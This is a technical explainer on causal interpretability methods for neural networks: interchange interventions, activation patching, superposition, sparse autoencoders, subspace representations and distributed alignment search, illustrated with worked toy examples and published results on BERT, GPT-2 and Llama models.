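A swap can distinguish between two algorithms only if they predict different outputs. Suppose a network adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and a researcher copies an internal state from its run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on the base input (1, 2, 3). An algorithm that adds *i* and *j* first predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and one that adds *j* and *k* first predicts 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab uses (1, 3, 5) as the base instead, so the first algorithm predicts 14 and the second predicts 12. With this base, the output will be 15 if the copied state holds the sum of all three numbers, and 9 if the state has no effect.

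*Mixing Mechanisms* applies the same idea to language models that have to remember which things go together in a text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) compares three ways a model could look up the answer: by the position of the relevant pair in the list, by the name in the question, or by a direct pointer to the answer. A pair of inputs that separates them could look like this:

- Base: Ann has pie, Bob has jam, Cal has tea, Dee has milk. What does Dee have?
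- Source: Bob has pie, Ann has tea, Cal has jam, Dee has milk. What does Ann have?

In the source, the question is about the second pair, the name is Ann, and the answer is "tea". If the swapped value is a position, the model should give the second item in the base, "jam". If it is a name, the model should look up Ann in the base and answer "pie". If it is a direct pointer, the model should answer "tea". If the swap has no effect, the answer is still "milk".

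The choice of input pair also limits what a swap can detect, since only information that differs between the two inputs can change the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" can show where a model handles the landmark. Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the prompt can show where it stores the language, but would miss the parts that handle the landmark, because the landmark hasn't changed.

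### What different scores mean

We have to compare a low IIA with the baseline that a useless location would score. This baseline is 50% if the algorithm's predicted answers after a swap are evenly split and unrelated to the original ones, but it was 75% in the example above. A score at the baseline is evidence only against the algorithm with its variable at that location. The network might still follow the algorithm but store the variable somewhere else, or spread it across neurons in a way that the chosen unit doesn't capture.

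For scores in between, Geiger, Wu and colleagues argue that a higher IIA better justifies reasoning about the algorithm instead of the network. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it matters which swaps fail. In the two-bit network, all six failures are among the eight swaps where the algorithm predicts "true", so the algorithm is a poor guide to those cases.

If IIA is 100% over every pair of inputs, a version of the algorithm that keeps only the tested intermediate variable is an abstraction of the network on those inputs. Real tasks have far too many pairs to test, so researchers usually test a sample. A perfect score on a sample supports the claim that the algorithm abstracts the network but doesn't prove it.

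Testing an algorithm with several intermediate variables also requires swapping more than one at a time. For example, a network might make three copies of an input bit and output the majority value. A mistaken algorithm might also have the three copies but take its output directly from the input, so that the copies have no effect. This algorithm passes every test that swaps one copy, because the other two still determine the majority in the network. Swapping two copies at once reveals the error, because it can change the network's output but not the algorithm's.

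### Early tests on language models

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) ran one of the first such tests on a language model. They built a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI). The sentences in each pair differ by one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. The task is to judge whether the first sentence entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is.

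Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers". A simple algorithm solves the task by working out how the two words are related, storing the result in a variable called *lexrel*, and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

BERT, trained only on an ordinary entailment dataset, got 94.4% of the MoNLI examples without negation right but only 2.2% of those with negation, apparently because it ignored the "not". After further training on some of the negated examples, it reached 90% on negated examples with words that training had not covered. This suggested that it had learned the general rule, but Geiger, Richardson and Potts wanted to know whether it computed *lexrel* as an intermediate step.

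The researchers considered 36 locations where BERT might store *lexrel*: the vectors at each of the 12 layers for the two words that differ and for a special token that BERT uses for classification. Linear probes could predict *lexrel* accurately at 34 of the 36, so the probes did little to narrow the search. Swapping between every pair of examples takes about 7 million runs per location, which was too much computation to repeat for all 36. The researchers instead ran a random sample of swaps at each location, picked the most promising one (the third layer, at the changed word in the second sentence), and ran all the swaps there.

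They looked for groups of examples in which every swap between two members gave the result that the algorithm predicts, rather than reporting an IIA. They also required some of these swaps to change BERT's answer, since otherwise a vector that BERT never uses could pass the test. The four largest groups they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth, so these groups are almost certainly not due to chance. But the largest group is less than 4% of the dataset, and the researchers chose its members because the swaps worked. They concluded that BERT "at least partially" follows the algorithm, which seems about right. They also noted that larger groups might exist, because their search was approximate and BERT might use different locations for different inputs.

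Geiger, Lu and colleagues followed this in 2021 with a harder dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI. In a typical example, the network has to recognize that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% right on new examples, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older type of network. The algorithm for this task works up a tree, from relations between words to relations between phrases to the final answer. The researchers tested 13 of its intermediate variables separately, trying dozens of locations in BERT for some of them. For each location, they ran a million swaps between 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly.

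The best result was for the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as "bread" and "fresh bread". At one location in BERT's fourth layer, every swap within a group of 383 examples worked. The largest groups for the other 12 variables had between 55 and 214 examples. No group in the LSTM had more than 25 examples, which makes it unlikely that the method would find large groups no matter which network it was tested on.

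The researchers also tested rival algorithms whose variable combined slightly different sets of words. All of them fell below 383, but one that also included the subject noun of the first sentence reached 372. Because this gap is so small, the experiment is much stronger evidence that BERT combines the words of the object phrase than that it combines only those words.

### Patching, mediation and causal scrubbing

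Researchers also replace internal values in several related methods, but draw different conclusions from the results. People often use "activation patching" as another name for the interchange intervention, and the swap can be identical, but researchers often use patching to explore a model before they have any algorithm in mind. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher copies activations from the first run into the second, one layer and position at a time, and looks for places where the answer moves toward "Paris". This shows where information about the landmark affects the answer, but not what the model computes from it.

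If a swap doesn't change the output, the swapped state may still contain the relevant information, although *PatchLens* says the information must be elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that needs correct signals from both *A* and *B*. If both are wrong, restoring *A* alone has no effect, even though *A* matters. If the component needs only one correct signal, corrupting *A* alone has no effect either. Running swaps in both directions helps catch these cases. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input or measuring the output can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

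*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition with two tracks, both of which used patching. In one, teams looked for a circuit, a set of components responsible for some behaviour, and succeeded if swapping everything outside the circuit barely changed the model's predictions. In the other, the only track that tested causal abstraction, teams looked for a variable and succeeded if swapping part of the model had the same effect as swapping that variable in an algorithm.

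Path patching swaps a connection instead of a component. If changing *A* affects *C*, the effect might be direct or go through *B*. To isolate the direct connection, a researcher runs the base input with *A* set to its value from the source input and *B* frozen at its base value, and records the resulting value of *C*. They then run the base input again with only *C* set to the recorded value. If the output changes, *A* affects the output through its direct connection to *C*.

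Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a component. In the adding network, changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output by 9, which is the total effect. Keeping the old input and changing only *h*₂ to its new value also raises the output by 9, which is the indirect effect through *h*₂. Changing the input while holding *h*₂ at its old value leaves the output unchanged, so the direct effect is zero and the whole effect passes through *h*₂. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that finding such a complete mediator amounts to testing a simple algorithm, a chain from input to mediator to output. This test doesn't establish what the mediator represents.

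Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from a specific algorithm but only makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, it would replace the values of the neurons for "the first pair matches" with their values from another input whose first pair also matches. It replaces the values of parts of the network that the algorithm treats as irrelevant with values from random inputs. Researchers then measure how much of its performance the network keeps. With an interchange intervention, they can also use values from an input whose first pair doesn't match and check whether the answer flips.

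Because causal scrubbing never tests such a flip, it can be too lenient. An algorithm in which every detail of the input matters at every step permits no real swaps, so it passes automatically. But causal scrubbing is stricter in another way, because it can send values from different inputs along the different paths out of a component, while an ordinary swap sends the same value to every later part of the network.

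### Two limits of the early method

The early experiments tested alignments one by one. Testing whole vectors at 36 locations already took too much computation to do in full, and a variable may occupy only part of a vector. The 768 numbers in each BERT vector can form about 10²³¹ groups. The Stanford AI Lab explainer suggests using probes and similar tools to guess which alignments are worth testing, but a bad guess can miss the right one.

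The method was also limited because it gave each variable its own neurons, as constructive abstraction requires. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran into both limits with a network trained on hierarchical equality. They tried to match the two equality checks to separate blocks of neighbouring neurons, and the best alignment they found had an IIA of 60%, where chance was 50%. Using a learned rotation, they found a different choice of neurons that reached 73%, so the search had missed a better alignment. This was still far from a match, although the network solved the task perfectly. On MoNLI, too, they found a perfect match in a version of BERT only after they stopped requiring the units to be neurons.

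## Candidate units: neurons, directions, subspaces and dictionary features

A unit can be anything inside the network that a researcher can change, from a layer's entire output to a single direction in activation space that combines thousands of neurons.

A good unit meets four requirements. It has one identifiable role, such as recording whether two shapes match. Researchers can change it without disturbing other variables. It is complete enough to control the behaviour, because if half of the information is stored elsewhere, swapping the unit won't reliably change the answer. Researchers can also find it with reasonable effort.

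These requirements conflict. The whole network, treated as a single unit, is complete and takes no effort to find, but it explains nothing. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the units researchers use, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) observe that smaller units tend to have clearer roles but are harder to search through. They also warn that methods requiring extra training to find a unit may produce one that the original network doesn't use. The choice of unit also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to edit a model may not mind if the unit is hard to interpret, while someone testing whether a network implements an algorithm needs swaps to have the predicted effects.

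### Layers and attention heads

The largest unit in common use is the full output of a layer. Each layer has only one, so researchers can test them all. But everything that affects the answer has to pass through it. If we replace a layer's output at every token with its value from the source input, the network gives its answer to the source input, and we learn nothing about the steps in between.

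Swapping a layer's output at a single token, as in the early experiments on BERT, is more informative because the other tokens keep their base values, but the swapped vector still mixes many variables. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend using whole layers mainly to narrow down a search or to edit a model. For example, researchers have changed the facts that a model recalls without isolating anything smaller than a layer.

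The attention part of a transformer layer consists of several parallel attention heads. Each head selects which tokens to draw information from and adds its output to the residual stream. There are far fewer heads than neurons, and some have recognisable functions, such as tracking syntax or linking different mentions of the same person. But nearly all heads have several functions, which are hard to list because a head's output has so many dimensions. If a researcher disables one head, others may also compensate for it, which makes it look less important than it normally is.

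### Neurons and polysemanticity

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, distinguish three hypotheses about how networks encode information:

- The privileged basis hypothesis holds that networks encode information along the axes of individual neurons.
- The linear representation hypothesis holds that they encode it in linear subspaces, which don't need to line up with neurons.
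- The non-linear representation hypothesis holds that they may encode it in arbitrary curved or otherwise non-linear sets of activations.

If the privileged basis hypothesis were true in general, constructive abstraction would work without any rotation. The hypothesis is most plausible inside an MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Sutter and colleagues describe most of the evidence for it as indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons. Mueller and colleagues describe more direct evidence from a translation model, in which researchers located neurons for tense, gender and number and confirmed their roles by changing their activations.

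A recent result supports using small groups of neurons as units of analysis. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, that add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into groups, and each group tracks a pattern in the sum that repeats at a different interval, such as every 2, 5 or 10.

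Neurons are easy to test one at a time, but there are far too many groups of neurons to test them all. Most neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Swapping its activation could change all three at once.

### Superposition

A network may have polysemantic neurons because it needs to represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, *A*, *B* and *C*. It can give each feature an arrow in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

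- *A* = (1, 0)
- *B* = (−0.5, 0.87)
- *C* = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the features that are present. To read off a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's vector and applies ReLU.

| Features present | Activation vector | Reading for *A* | Reading for *B* | Reading for *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
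| *B* | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *C* | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *A*, *B* and *C* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present, gives weaker readings when there are two, and fails completely when there are three. The trade-off is worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them, but each feature still has its own direction.

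Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that real networks represent many more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) restate the hypothesis in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In their version, an activation vector is a sum of a few active features from a collection much larger than the number of dimensions, and the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. Three directions can't all be nearly perpendicular to one another in two dimensions, but an enormous number can be in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the features interfere much less there.

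Superposition makes it difficult to swap one feature without changing others. Take a base input with only *B* present and a source input with only *A*. The arrow for *A* lies along the first axis, so swapping that direction replaces the base's first coordinate, −0.5, with 1, giving (1, 0.87). The reading for *A* is now 1, as intended, but the reading for *B* has dropped from 1 to 0.25. Rotating the plane can't solve this, because a plane has only two independent coordinates and there are three features.

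### Single directions

Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the linear representation hypothesis to Paul Smolensky, who in 1986 developed the idea that networks represent concepts as linear structures. The hypothesis became popular in language research in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", suggesting that a single direction stood for gender.

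The early evidence was more mixed than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Since then, researchers have found directions in language models for the sentiment of a review, the latitude of a city, the truth of a statement and many other things.

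Researchers can find a direction by training a linear probe, or by averaging the activations for two groups of inputs and subtracting one average from the other. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, which is called steering, often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Directions are usually easier to interpret than neurons and allow more precise control. But there are infinitely many of them, so researchers cannot test them all, and a direction that a probe finds may have no effect on the output.

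A linear probe can also fail because it targets the wrong variable, even when the network's encoding is linear. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for the current player's pieces versus the opponent's reached 99%. The network encoded the board linearly, but from the perspective of the player about to move.

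Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but it is hard to see what could refute the weak one. They argue that a claim about linearity should specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. I think causal tests should meet the same standard, since a direction that has an effect in one layer may have none in another.

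### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they have to know what they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this. An SAE takes an activation vector *h*, computes how active each of its features is, and rebuilds the vector from the active ones:

feature activations = ReLU(*E* *h*)

rebuilt *h* = *D* × feature activations

Each column of the matrix *D* is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary, which usually has many more directions than *h* has dimensions. Training adjusts *E* and *D* to minimise

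(distance between *h* and rebuilt *h*)² + λ × (number of active features)

The number λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. In practice, researchers replace the count of features used with a smoother penalty so that gradient descent works.

This suits superposition well. In the two-neuron example, an SAE can use the three arrows as its dictionary and the readings in the table as its feature activations. It then recovers any feature that occurs alone, but if *A* and *B* occur together, both readings are 0.5 and the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be. SAEs for real models also leave a reconstruction error, so the features don't capture everything the network might use.

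Some SAE features clearly affect behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up steered the model's answers toward the bridge. But SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, and the objective above doesn't include the features' effects on the output, so each feature needs its own causal test. An algorithm's variables must also be independently settable, but SAE features can't all be, because there are more features than dimensions.

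A concept may also be spread over many dictionary directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values lie along a curve or surface in activation space. It shows that an SAE can capture such a shape either with a compact group of features that together span it or with features that each respond to one region of it. In the second case, swapping one feature would change only a small part of the concept.

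### Subspaces with more than one dimension

Days of the week are the best-studied example of a concept that seems to need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features that point in similar directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days form a circle in calendar order within some of these groups, and the months form another circle.

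A plane isn't automatically a two-dimensional unit, because it may just contain two separate one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- Its parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- It is a mixture of parts that are never active together, such as separate features for different breeds of dog.

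A circle fails both tests, because its horizontal coordinate tightly limits its vertical one, so the two aren't independent, and both are active at most points. Real activations satisfy such definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues gave each group a graded score. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The intervention had four steps:

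1. Find a plane in which the activations for the different days lie close to evenly spaced points on a circle.
2. Run a question about one day, and move its activation to the circle's point for another day.
3. Replace everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions.
4. Check whether the model now favours the answer for the new day.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector at that token. Because the third step removes any other copies of the day, the experiment shows that the plane is enough to supply the day, but not whether it is the only place that does.

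Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding numbers, using units other than the circle, rather than by moving around the circle. To work out six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. When they moved the state that holds the sum from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The circle represents the input month at that month's token, but a circle for the answer appears at the final token only several layers after the model has computed the sum. These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who intervened mainly at the input token.

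It is also doubtful that the points between the days represent times between them. Engels and colleagues saw that "very early" on a day moves its activation toward the previous day, which suggested a continuous representation of time. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the time of day the model predicted by about a minute, while an equally large push in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

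*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported that behaviour changes smoothly when moving along such curves, and recast the search for the right direction as a search for the right geometry. Gupta and colleagues could reproduce the smooth changes only near the output. When they steered at the second layer, the behaviour changed in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and shifting rapidly in between. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept like colour may well behave differently. An ordinary swap can't distinguish separate states from a continuous curve, because it only inserts values that real inputs produce.

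A subspace can hold a variable that is too complex for one direction and too spread out for a group of neurons. Mueller and colleagues consider subspaces most useful for testing a specific hypothesis, because finding a subspace usually requires a proposed algorithm and pairs of inputs that isolate the variable. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, learns the subspace from such pairs.

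### Non-linear codes

Some researchers count circles as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis because they take "linear" to mean one-dimensional. A circle is still linear under the broader definition that Sutter and colleagues use, since it lies in a plane that researchers can swap as a whole. A variable that no subspace isolates is much harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found non-linear representations in small gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a single state vector. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them. The smallest networks stored the tokens at every position in the same directions but at a different magnitude for each position, which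 the researchers compare to the layers of an onion.

Here is a toy version with two tokens, X = (1, 0) and Y = (0, 1). Suppose that the network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, and adds them up. The sequence X, Y, X becomes (1.01, 0.1). To decode it:

1. The first coordinate is the largest, so the first token is X. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1).
2. The second coordinate is now the largest, so the second token is Y. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0).
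3. The third token is X.

Each coordinate holds information about all three positions, and no direction belongs to the middle token alone. We can still change that token from Y to X by adding 0.1 × (X − Y), which gives (1.11, 0).

Csordás and colleagues compared three kinds of intervention on the trained networks. The first swaps a linear subspace for each token, and the second swaps one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third replaces a token using a size learned for its position, as in the toy version. The table shows how often the network produced the right sequence after each intervention.

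| Size of state vector | One subspace per token | One subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly without intervention, so they had stored the tokens somewhere. The linear search succeeded on small control networks that didn't receive their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence, so network size alone doesn't explain why it failed.

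This counterexample to the strong hypothesis is convincing but narrow. An onion code suits a network that retrieves items in a fixed order, because the network must remove each layer to reach the next. Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers learn such codes. The onion intervention also works well on the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each token, so we can't tell which code a network uses from the intervention's success alone.

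Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. Two papers from 2026 come closer. One of them, *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, reports that a learned non-linear change to how two models refuse requests worked much better than a linear version. This shows that a more flexible intervention helps, but the underlying variable could still be represented linearly.

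In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-2 models store instructions such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly." They copied the vectors at the end of the instruction into a run that contained only the question. Copying vectors from two layers together often improved results by more than the two separate improvements combined. The vectors for different instructions are still linearly separable, so the non-linearity lies in how the model combines them across layers. A researcher who swaps one layer at a time could underestimate each layer's contribution.

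Neither paper demonstrates a non-linearly encoded variable, so the statement from 2025 still appears to hold for large language models. Most causal tests still use linear subspaces, and even a single layer contains infinitely many candidates.

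## Learning a rotation that exposes the variables

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace of a network's activations to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) introduced it as a replacement for testing groups of neurons one by one. DAS uses gradient descent to look for a rotation of activation space such that swapping the first few rotated coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

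### Two neurons and a 20-degree tilt

The paper's running example is a network that takes two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It resembles the tilted network described earlier, but its output has a threshold:

- *h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂
- *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂
- output = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "true"

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer holds the two bits rotated by that angle. The output is 0.08 on the input (1, 1) and negative on the other three inputs, so the network always answers correctly.

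The proposed algorithm copies the first bit into *V*₁ and the second into *V*₂, then checks whether both are 1. Suppose we test whether *h*₁ stores *V*₁, using the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). In the algorithm, *V*₁ changes from 0 to 1, so the answer should become "true". In the network, the neuron values are (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Setting the first neuron to its source value gives (0.60, 0.94), and the output is −0.26, which means "false".

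The test works if we first rotate the hidden layer by −20 degrees:

1. The base neurons (−0.34, 0.94) become (0, 1), and the source neurons (0.60, 1.28) become (1, 1). These are the original bits.
2. Swapping the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1).
3. Rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28).
4. The output is 0.08, which means "true".

We could read the correct angle off the weights here, but in a real network we would have to search for it. The table shows the output after swapping the first rotated coordinate, for two pairs of inputs and four angles. The algorithm predicts "true" for both pairs, so both outputs should be positive.

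| Rotation | Base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | Base (1, 1), source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| −10° | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| −20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −30° | 0.14 | −0.16 |

A search that used only the first pair would rotate too far, because the output for that pair keeps rising until about −32 degrees. The second pair prevents this. If we swap each coordinate separately for every pair of inputs, all 32 swaps succeed at any angle between about −14 and −23 degrees, so the swaps only narrow the rotation down to that range. Without any rotation, 30 of the 32 still succeed, which gives the unrotated neurons an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 94% even though they are the wrong units.

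### The swap in general

In a larger network, *h* is a vector of *d* activations and the rotation is a *d* × *d* matrix *R*. To swap a variable that occupies *k* dimensions, we multiply the base and source activations by *R*, replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source, and multiply the result by the transpose of *R*, which undoes the rotation. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the new activations.

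If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can take its values from a different source input. Any remaining coordinates keep their base values. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. Guerner and colleagues discovered the same kind of subspace swap independently in 2023, according to *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting language models.

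There is an equivalent way to write the swap that doesn't need the whole rotation. If *W* is the matrix made of the first *k* rows of *R*, then

new *h* = *h*(base) + *W*ᵀ(*W* *h*(source) − *W* *h*(base))

This measures how the source and the base differ within the subspace and adds that difference to the base. In the two-neuron network, *W* is the single direction (0.94, 0.34). The source's reading along this direction is 1 and the base's is 0, so we add (0.94, 0.34) to (−0.34, 0.94) and get (0.60, 1.28), as before.

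*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, rearranges the formula to take the part inside the subspace from the source and everything else from the base. *What is DAS doing?*, an online note, checks the equivalence in four dimensions. When the base is (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*), the source is (*e*, *f*, *g*, *h*), and the subspace is spanned by the second and third axes, both procedures give (*a*, *f*, *g*, *d*).

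The second form also shows that rotating the axes within the subspace changes *W* but not the swap. When *k* is more than 1, DAS therefore identifies only the subspace as a whole, and researchers shouldn't interpret the learned directions one by one.

### The loss and the training loop

Gradient descent can't maximise IIA directly. A tiny change to the rotation usually leaves every answer the same, so the score gives no hint about which way to turn. DAS instead minimises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on how probable the network considers the algorithm's answer after each swap:

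loss(*R*) = −Σ over pairs (*b*, *s*) of log *p*(H(*b*; *V* ← *s*))

Here H(*b*; *V* ← *s*) is the algorithm's answer on base *b* when *V* takes its value from source *s*, and *p* is the probability the network assigns that answer after the matching swap under *R*. A pair contributes 2.3 to the loss if this probability is 10% and 0.1 if it is 90%.

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library for interventions and shows one training step on GPT-2. The base prompt is "The capital of Spain is", the source prompt is "The capital of Italy is", and the target answer is "Rome". The step adjusts a single direction in the residual stream at the country's token, so that replacing the base activation along that direction with the source activation makes "Rome" more likely.

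Training repeats these steps, usually on many pairs at once:

1. Choose a base and a source, and run the algorithm with the variable swapped to get the target answer.
2. Run the network on the source and save the activations at the chosen location.
3. Run the network on the base, make the swap under the current rotation, and let the network finish.
4. Calculate the loss.
5. Work backwards through the later layers to find how the loss depends on the rotation, and adjust the rotation slightly.

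The algorithm supplies all the labels. In Stanford NLP's tutorial on hierarchical equality, for example, the base is BBCD and the source is ABCC. The first pair matches in the base but not in the source, so after the swap neither pair matches, and the target answer changes from "false" to "true".

Only the rotation changes, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher must choose the algorithm, the location in the network, the number of dimensions for each variable, and the pairs of inputs. They must also be able to generate inputs for which they know the variable's value. As with other interchange interventions, they don't need to write down value maps.

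The 2021 work that retrained a two-bit network until its swaps succeeded used the same kind of loss as DAS, but it kept the alignment fixed and trained the network to follow the algorithm. DAS leaves the network unchanged and searches for an alignment under which it already follows the algorithm.

DAS also differs from linear probing because its loss depends on what the rest of the network does with the activations. Wu and colleagues compared the two on the language model Pythia-6.9B, using sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". At each layer and token, they looked for a single direction that carries gender. Linear probes classified gender perfectly almost everywhere, but DAS found a direction that controls the pronoun in far fewer places.

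The inserted values must come from the network's own run on a source input. *ReFT* removes this restriction. It uses the same formula but replaces the source's reading, *W* *h*(source), with the output of a small trained function. This lets the swap teach a model new tasks, and it beat existing methods on commonsense reasoning with 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA, a standard method. This success is not evidence that the original model already contained a particular variable. DAS, by contrast, can only transfer values that the network computed, though it chooses the directions along which to transfer them.

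If training finds a rotation that works, researchers usually conclude that the network contains the variable. Wu says this explicitly in *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction*, and adds that other researchers have pointed out possible limitations. Sutter and colleagues write that researchers assume a low loss is sufficient evidence that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

### Why the map is a rotation

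The loss doesn't require a rotation. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible function would work in principle, as long as gradient descent can adjust it, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines DAS in this general way. The original method uses an orthogonal matrix, whose rows are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Such a matrix can rotate or reflect activation space but can't stretch it.

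One advantage of an orthogonal matrix is that converting activations into the new coordinates and back changes them only by rounding error, because the matrix's transpose is its inverse. Huang and colleagues contrast this with sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction error can change the output even if the swap itself should have no effect.

Orthogonality also leaves fewer choices in the search. Once a subspace is chosen, everything perpendicular to it keeps its base value. If the map could stretch and skew the space, the search would also involve choosing which other directions keep their base values.

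Because the map is restricted to a rotation, it can cleanly separate two variables only if their directions are perpendicular. Suppose one bit moves the activations by (1, 0) and another moves them by (0.6, 0.8). The base has both bits at 0, so its activations are (0, 0), and the source has both at 1, so its activations are (1.6, 0.8). Setting only the first bit to 1 should give (1, 0). Swapping along the first bit's direction gives (1.6, 0) instead, because the second bit also contributes to the source's first coordinate. A linear map that allows skewing can produce the correct (1, 0). *What is DAS doing?* mentions an attempt to allow stretching that revealed new structure, but I would treat this as a lead rather than a result, since the note only reports it from a conversation.

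A full rotation also takes more memory and computation as networks grow. With 512 activations, the matrix has 262,144 entries. But the second form of the swap needs only *W*, which has 1,024 entries for two directions in the same space. Huang and colleagues used this shortcut on Llama 2 7B. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a full rotation would have almost 17 million entries, while 32 directions need about 131,000. Feucht and colleagues describe DAS in this reduced form in 2026.

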